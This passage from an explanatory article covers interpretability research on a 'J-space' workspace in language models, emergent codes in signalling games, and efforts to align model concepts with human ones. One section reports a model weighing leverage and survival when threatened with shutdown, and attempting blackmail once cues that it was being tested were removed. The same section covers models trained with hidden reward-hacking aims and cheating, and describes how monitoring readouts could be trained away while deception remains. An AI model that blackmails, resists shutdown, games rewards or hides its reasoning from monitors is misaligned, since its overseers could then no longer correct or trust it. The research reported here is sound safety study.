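| End of a rhyming couplet | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 → 63 | 49 | 133 |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 42 → 63 | 49 | 70 |

The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. After the swap, later layers retrieved the number of legs on an ant, much as the receiver in He and Wu's test retrieved a new person from its own list. The two arithmetic rows are especially convincing because inserting the same number at different stages gave different answers, each correct for the remaining steps. The couplet shows planning, since changing the rhyme word also changed the word before it.

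On 50 questions that needed one unspoken intermediate step, swapping the vector for that step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from the "spider" vector already containing some of the answer "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

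Swaps were less reliable when Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one concept could serve many purposes. They used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, but number-word swaps never worked. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in directions that the lens misses.

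The rest of the residual stream also contains information about these concepts. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part had about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, the rate for the outside part fell to 6 per cent. The model therefore mainly used the part inside the J-space to reach the answer, even though most of the information lay outside it.

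### What the model does without it

The same information can pass through the J-space in one task and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

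A test with line lengths gave a similar result. A model continuing text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters are on each line, but no count appeared in the J-space. The count did appear when researchers asked the model for it, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

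Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally, on fourteen tasks. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that were candidates for the intact model's next output, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning rather than text production.

| Effect of the strongest ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
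| Performance well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, questions with an intermediate step, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much less harm with written steps than without | School mathematics problems, tested both ways |

The mathematics results fit the idea that written reasoning replaces some of what the workspace does. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, a model has to carry 21 and then 42 from layer to layer. If it writes "21", it can read the number from the text for the next step.

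Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the ablated model as having lost "its higher-order cognitive functions". That overstates the result, because the model still answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will need the J-space. Ablating it badly impaired translation, even though language models have had a lot of practice at translating. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could simply mean whatever a model can do without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing survives the ablation would be true by definition. The tests with Spanish and with line lengths are stronger evidence because they hold the information constant and change only how the model has to use it.

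A suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache led to another such test. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France without naming it. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when told to name a country the sentence did not describe, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before the removal. The early J-space therefore seems to help a model hold back an obvious answer.

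After a milder ablation, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, but its writing became flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of other people's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for bad news, also became flatter. The J-space therefore supports language about experience in general, and the result gives no particular reason to think the model was reporting experiences of its own.

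### Unspoken signs of misbehaviour

The workspace content most useful to people supervising a model is what the model leaves out of its text. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, its J-space contained "leverage" as it read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also contained "fake" and "fictional".

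Gurnee and colleagues removed about 28 tokens related to recognising a test, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran the scenario 180 times with and without them.

| | Intact | Signs of a test removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000, assuming the runs were independent. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But the result means a perfect score on a safety test can be misleading if the model recognises the test.

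The lens also found traces of objectives that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to seek high scores from a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, by exploiting its supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. It had also learned to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens found neither word in this model. Neither word ever appeared in the J-space of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

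Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Just as it began to respond to ordinary coding requests, the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its workspace. The signs were already there after it trained on documents describing such cheats, before any reinforcement learning. Later safety training weakened but did not remove them.

In these cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about what a model had represented internally in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using natural-language autoencoders, a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences. It did much worse on the other two. In one of those, a user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. The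 autoencoders showed signs of Russian early in the message, but the lens did not. The comparison favoured the autoencoders because the correct answers came from them.

An objection can also appear in a model's J-space without the model acting on it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had not chosen. "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. The effect was much weaker in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. That earlier version already had a J-space, so learning to predict text was enough to produce one.

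### Training a model to reflect

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", along with a written reflection based on Anthropic's principles for the model. Training rewarded the model only for producing the reflection, not for how it did the task.

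They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and a grader scored each summary's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The other used 100 scenarios in which the instructions contained a hidden request to deceive the user.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Fabricated bug | Hidden request to deceive |
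|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethical words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethical words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space after training. Removing a group of these words reversed about 80 per cent of the improvement on the first test and about half on the second. On the second test, removing them also made the untrained model worse, so some of that reversal may be a general effect of the removal.

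This is good evidence that the words in the J-space influenced behaviour. But if training can add "honestly" to the J-space, other training might remove "fake" from it while leaving the deception in place. Something similar happened in the small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, where the chain of thought mentioned shortcuts less while the solutions showed more signs of them. In the reflection experiment, the words and the behaviour improved together, but they might not if developers trained a model to produce harmless readouts.

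### What the lens misses

The lens can detect only concepts that fit in a single token. In the email scenario, it could detect "black" but not "blackmail". To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to that word. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens could not do. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

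The lens also doesn't show which concepts belong together, a property called binding. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could all be active whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. A supervisor might therefore be unable to tell a model that plans to deceive a user from one that has noticed a user trying to deceive it. In the prompt-injection test, a model read fabricated search results, and the readout included "fake" and "fraud" because the model had recognised someone else's trick.

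Some readouts make no sense to researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise or unfamiliar concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know how information gets into the J-space. Their most serious warning is that misbehaviour a model has repeated often enough might become as automatic as continuing a passage in Spanish, and might then leave no trace in the J-space. They therefore recommend the lens as one monitoring tool among several and do not claim it would be sufficient.

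### A workspace or a shared format

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their comments as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. This makes it unlikely that the J-space is a quirk of Claude. On some of the Qwen prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In those cases, the model might not take two separate steps, because the concept and the answer could both depend on something more general. For example, "France" and "Paris" could both draw on a direction for French things.

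The replication adds to earlier evidence from other methods. Gurnee and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who had used the logit lens to find the intermediate step in such questions and had changed that step to redirect the answers. Anthropic has released its code, and people can try its lens on open models through a public website.

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace. He expects models to have such a memory because it is efficient. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" before it can tell whether a question about sport will follow. Many later computations might need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in one consistent direction that all of them can read, just as programmers give different parts of a program a common interface. The Jacobian lens would find that direction because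 the model can use the stored fact to say "basketball". On this view, the J-space is a shared format for reusable information, which a network could develop without anything like the competition for access in a brain.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that only some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find strong evidence for this. A stronger claim is that those representations form a single stream, with shared machinery that selects what enters and passes it on. They find signs of this but no conclusive evidence. The strongest claim is that the stream also coordinates specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires, but the paper itself does not claim to have found separate modules.

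Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens looks for directions with large effects on later output, which makes the wide influence of these directions within the network less surprising. Gurnee and colleagues do have evidence of some shared machinery. In the workspace layers, the blocks of neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads also carries J-space content between tokens. When the researchers disabled that set, the top 1 per cent of heads on this measure, the rate at which the model could report an inserted concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues consider this the right kind of evidence, but they would like to see heads that carry J-space content more completely and accurately.

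Activity in the brain can also loop between regions and keep a thought going (recurrence), whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a key difference but suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers can function like successive loops, as in the arithmetic example, and each written token starts another pass. Dehaene and Naccache also helped devise a test of whether the J-space can hold information over a delay. The test gives the model sequences in which the first word determines the last, for example "violin" and "river", with a varying number of words in between. Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space harms prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent.

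The form of the J-space may depend on the kinds of output a model can produce. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it consists of words because a language model can act only by producing tokens. They predict that models that also generate images could have visual content in their workspaces. In vision-language models, which read both images and text, other researchers have found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control which part of an image the model looks at and reports looking at. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that these heads play the same role as the ones that carry J-space content.

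### What this means for designing a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a general solution to flexible reasoning that brains and machines reach independently. If they are right, designers who build workspaces into models are building something useful. But ordinary training may already provide much of the benefit, in which case a designed workspace would improve generalisation less.

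The swaps show that it is useful for many parts of a network to read the same representation, but they are less clear evidence that the representation's limited capacity is useful. Nobody has tested whether a model would reason worse if its J-space could hold more, so the limit may be a side effect of how the model represents concepts rather than a source of its ability.

The main difficulty for supervision is that computations can bypass the J-space, so it is not a true bottleneck. In the arithmetic example, swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result, 21, into it. Attention also lets the model retrieve almost anything it has represented at earlier tokens. Still, the J-space's small share of the variance influences some answers far more than the rest does, so its size does not show that most reasoning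 happens elsewhere. Finding "fraud" in the J-space is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is harmless.

A designed workspace could, in principle, close these bypasses. It would have to do so without adding too much computation, because the Jacobian lens already works on trained models and needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer. It would also have to carry the reasoning as well as the conclusions. In some of He and Wu's networks, the workspace didn't carry the reasoning even when it was the only route between modules. It did in their AFGW models, but those are tiny and answer only simple questions.

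Developers might instead train existing models to rely more on the J-space. They could measure progress with Gurnee and colleagues' tests, by checking how often a swap changes the answer and how much information still gets through when they hold the J-space fixed. Reflection training shows that developers can change what the J-space contains, but not that they can make a model do all its consequential reasoning there.

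## Whether bottlenecked models think in human concepts

The J-space holds concepts that people have words for, but it occurs in models trained on human writing. Concept bottlenecks use human concepts because their designers build them in. The fifth premise of the safety argument assumes that a narrow channel would by itself lead a network to human concepts, and neither case shows whether it would.

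### Four tests of human-compatibility

To say that a model reasons in human concepts can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

| Test | What researchers would check |
|---|---|
| Naming | Whether people can say what a variable stands for, well enough for someone else to tell when it is high |
| Prediction | Whether people can work out the model's output from its variables, even after someone changes one |
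| Similarity | Whether the model treats the same things as alike that people do |
| Learning | Whether people can learn a variable from examples and apply it to new cases |

A chess engine could describe every position with ten numbers and play the move that leads to the highest total. If no player recognised any of the ten, the engine would fail the naming test but pass the prediction test. Someone who saw that one move led to a total of 3.1 and another to 2.4 could predict that the engine would choose the first, without knowing why it was better.

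The engine could also pass the similarity test. Suppose players judge positions by king safety, *a*, and control of the centre, *b*, while two of the engine's numbers are (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, like the diagonal coordinates of the dot in the earlier example. This kind of mixing preserves distances, so a position with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 is 2 units away from one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 in both sets of numbers. The engine's numbers would then place the same positions close together as players do, even though neither number means anything to players.

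Only an experiment could settle the learning test, since the channel is ten numbers wide whether or not people can learn what those numbers represent. Researchers could show players positions where the seventh number is high and others where it is low, then ask them to sort new positions. If the players succeeded, they could coin a word for the distinction, and the number would then pass the naming test as well.

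### Codes that networks invent

In research on emergent communication, two networks cooperate on a task by exchanging symbols through a narrow channel. The symbols start out meaningless, and training rewards the networks only for succeeding at the task. Researchers then check whether the resulting code is compositional, meaning that each part of a message stands for one part of the meaning, as "red" and "square" do in "red square".

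In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks to play a guessing game. The answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as a green dotted square. The questioner cannot see it and must identify two of the three properties. They talk for two rounds, each producing one symbol per round. Both gain 1 point if the questioner gets both properties right and lose 10 if not. The networks trained on 80 per cent of the 64 objects and learned to get all of these right in all three versions of the game. The remaining objects were used to test how well the code generalised.

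| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has a memory | Most bits in the two replies | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 12 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 7.2 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 4 | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. This works like a codebook, so a new object has no entry. In the second version, the answerer spread each answer over both rounds, and a symbol's meaning depended on the question and the round. This was less like language than one might expect with three properties and twelve possible values. The symbols had stable meanings only in the third version. For example, the questioner used one symbol to ask about colour, and the answerer's "1" always meant blue.

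The bits column helps explain this. It takes 6 bits to identify one of 64 objects, so even the twelve-symbol channel had room for a complete codebook. In the last version, the replies could carry exactly the 4 bits that two properties require. But Kottur and colleagues also removed the answerer's memory when they cut its vocabulary, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower channel.

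Narrowing a channel can even rule out a readable code. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a speaker network had to describe six properties, each with ten possible values, using a string of between 19 and 25 bits. Twenty bits are enough to give each of the million combinations its own string. But a compositional code, which uses a separate block of bits for each property, needs 24, because three bits can distinguish only eight values and so each block needs four.

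No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Some of the larger ones succeeded with 22 or 23, but only by mixing the properties together. Perfectly compositional codes appeared only once the channel had 24 bits. They needed the extra bits partly because the symbols were binary. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a compositional code would need only six symbols and waste no capacity. Still, the most compact code is not always the easiest to read, so a designer who keeps narrowing a channel may push a network from the readable code to the compact one.

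Resnick and colleagues had also expected networks with too many parameters to memorise the training examples instead of finding a compositional code. One network did, scoring 100 per cent on the training data and zero on new combinations. But this was rare, and they found no size above which networks usually memorised.

### Generalising with an unreadable code

Kottur and colleagues' results seem to link readability to generalisation, since the code people could read also generalised best. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found that this link disappears in larger worlds. Their sender describes an object with two to four properties, each with up to 100 values, and the receiver has to reconstruct it. Once there were enough possible objects, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. Chaabouni and colleagues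 warn against drawing conclusions about generalisation from very small worlds, and cite Kottur and colleagues' game as an example.

One study measured how compositional a code was by checking whether each position in a message carried information about only one property. A position's score was the information it gave about its main property, minus the information it gave about the next one, divided by the total information in that position. A symbol that carries 3 bits, with 2.4 about colour and 0.3 about shape, scores (2.4 − 0.3)/3 = 0.7. A perfect code scores 1. In one setting, codes that generalised to more than 98 per cent of new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Generalisation was significantly related to at least one of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 settings.

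Even one of the most compositional codes would be hard for a person to read correctly. Its messages had three symbols. The third symbol mostly gave the first property, and the second symbol mostly gave the second property. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the third symbol and scrambled the other two, the receiver still got the first property right 89 per cent of the time. With only the second symbol intact, it got the second property right 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but it resolved the remaining ambiguity in both of the others. Someone who learned what the second and third symbols usually mean would think they understood the code, but would regularly misread it.

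These networks also needed spare channel capacity. The smallest channel that worked in each of the larger settings allowed, on average, 5.9 times as many messages as there were objects, whereas a perfectly compositional code would have needed no extra messages.

### The pressure to teach

If neither a narrow channel nor the need to generalise reliably produces a language-like code, human languages must be compositional for some other reason. One possible reason is that each generation has to learn the language from the last. Chaabouni and colleagues cite many experiments with people and simulations in which languages became more compositional as they were repeatedly taught to new learners. Two lists of 100 words, which combine into 10,000 pairs, are much easier to pass on than a codebook of 10,000 unrelated entries.

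Their own experiment tested the reverse, whether compositional codes are easier to teach. They froze trained senders and paired each with new receivers that had to learn its code. The more compositional the code, the faster a new receiver learned it (a correlation of 0.87) and the better it decoded new combinations (0.80). The correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.50 when the receivers had a different architecture, a situation closer to that of a human reader.

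Later work casts doubt even on this. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni tested hand-made codes and concluded that a code need not be compositional to be learned quickly or to generalize well. Invented codes may be easy to learn because of some other feature that tends to accompany compositionality.

All these games also made the task much easier by using inputs already divided into properties such as colour and shape. A code could be human-like simply by keeping that division. A network reasoning about camera images would first need to find the properties, and methods for learning causal variables have mostly failed at that step.

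### Training on human judgements

A more direct approach is to measure how closely a model's similarity judgements match people's, and to train the model to match them better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines a model's alignment with people as the share of questions of the form "Is *a* more like *b* or *c*?" that the model and people answer the same way.

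Their theory treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering such questions, and the student interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share *ε* of questions, each answer carries at most

*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

useful bits.

| Share of disagreement | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
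|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student who knows that 90 per cent of the answers will seem wrong can reverse them, which explains the odd result in the last row. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, where models with middling alignment learn worst from a few examples.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements and found roughly this pattern. The pattern also appeared in robustness tests. The figures below are percentages of images the models classified correctly.

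| Images | Five most aligned models | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The groups are small, and some of these models may simply be better overall. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths allowed for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between robustness and distance from average alignment were real but modest, between 0.11 and 0.24. Human concepts also may not be necessary. A family of models called BEiT had very low alignment but still learned well from few examples, perhaps because it had found useful features that people don't rely on.

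In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the alignment of existing models and measured the effects, which is better evidence of cause and effect. They observed that vision models are fairly good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. One model placed lizards near plants with a similar texture or background, whereas people would group them with other animals.

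Their method, AligNet, has three steps. First, they adjusted a large vision model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, using a collection of 1,854 objects. This model, the teacher, then made the same kind of choice for a much larger set of photographs, grouped in threes that usually had two from one broad category and one from another. Finally, they trained other models, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher scores the similarity of a dog and a cat at 3, and of each to a car at 1, softmax gives a 79 per cent chance that the car is the odd one out. Training on this probability teaches the student the teacher's confidence as well as its choice.

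Before this training, the models agreed with the majority of people on broad distinctions 36 to 57 per cent of the time; guessing would give 33 per cent. Afterwards they agreed 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more often than individual people agreed with the majority of the others (62 per cent). The models' uncertainty also began to correlate with how long people took to decide.

Generalisation improved too. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the models did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and accuracy on the photographs that most models misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Part of the gain could come from the teacher's skill, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that copying a teacher network tended to raise alignment and few-shot learning together.

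AligNet did this by using human judgements to reshape what the model represents, without reducing its capacity. The channel in the signalling games limited how much information the networks could send, but didn't determine which information they sent. Using human judgements seems a much more dependable way to get a model to share people's sense of what is alike than relying on a bottleneck. It does require human data, though a fairly small amount had a large effect here.

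When *Nature* published the work in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called it a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems. AligNet addresses only the similarity test, which is enough to justify "intuitive" but not "trustworthy". A model can group things as people do and still, like the imagined chess engine, use variables that nobody can name, and its decisions may be no easier to predict. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that similarity depends on context and varies between cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system might do better without.

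### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet it developed many concepts familiar to human players. According to the technology news site The Decoder, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, then learned much basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Working on the same problem can evidently lead a network to some of the same concepts as people, even without human language.

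Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction, *v*, in the network's internal vectors. To find one, they compared positions from a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, *z*⁺, with positions from a line it rejected, *z*⁻, and searched for a direction with few non-zero entries such that

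*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Activations along such a direction are higher in positions AlphaZero plays toward than in positions it avoids. Schut and colleagues then discarded any concept that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could, and any that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples.

In the final test, four grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, though nobody had named or defined the concepts for them.

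Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, so one more correct answer raises a score by 6 to 8 percentage points, and some of the improvement could come from practice. Even so, these players were among the best in the world and had presumably learned most of what humans know about chess. The result is reasonable evidence that a concept can be useful, unfamiliar and learnable. It passes the learning test but not the naming test, and it partly passes the prediction test because the players' score depended on finding AlphaZero's move.

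Schut and colleagues had to use a purpose-built search to extract the concepts from a wide network without a bottleneck. A bottleneck might have made the concepts easier to find, but nobody has run the same experiment on a network that has one.

### When people lack the concept

The results with AlphaZero also support an objection to the idea of human-compatible reasoning. A system that is better than people at something may be better because it uses concepts they don't have. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist and a 21st-century chemist watching the same reaction. The alchemist would struggle to learn from what the chemist shows him. If the alchemist were in charge and insisted on explanations in terms of alchemy, the chemist would have to do worse chemistry or give explanations that weren't the real ones.

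A model limited to an incomplete list of human concepts may lose accuracy or leak other information through them. How much this matters depends on the task. Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks lost accuracy on birds but not on x-rays, presumably because doctors already had good concepts for arthritis. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human concepts to be a poor guide in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model should match the laws of physics instead.

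Some evidence suggests that strong models move away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but a more ordinary explanation is that the network may have finished using these concepts by the later layers and be representing candidate moves.

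The best answer to the objection is that people can learn new concepts, as the alchemist could by studying chemistry. Goyal and Bengio made a similar point about people coining new words, and the grandmasters show that such learning can work in practice. A designer could therefore let a system use whatever variables it needs and teach people the important ones, instead of restricting it to a list drawn up in advance. This would remove one of the main causes of leakage.

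It is hard to judge from the chess study how far people could learn a model's concepts, because the filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. The study therefore provides little evidence about the concepts that failed. The students were also experts who already knew nearly everything related to what they were missing, and in chess they could check themselves against a clear answer. There may also be too many concepts to learn. Steerling-8B has about 101,000 that its designers never named. At 16 examples each, a person would have to study about 1.6 million examples to learn them all.
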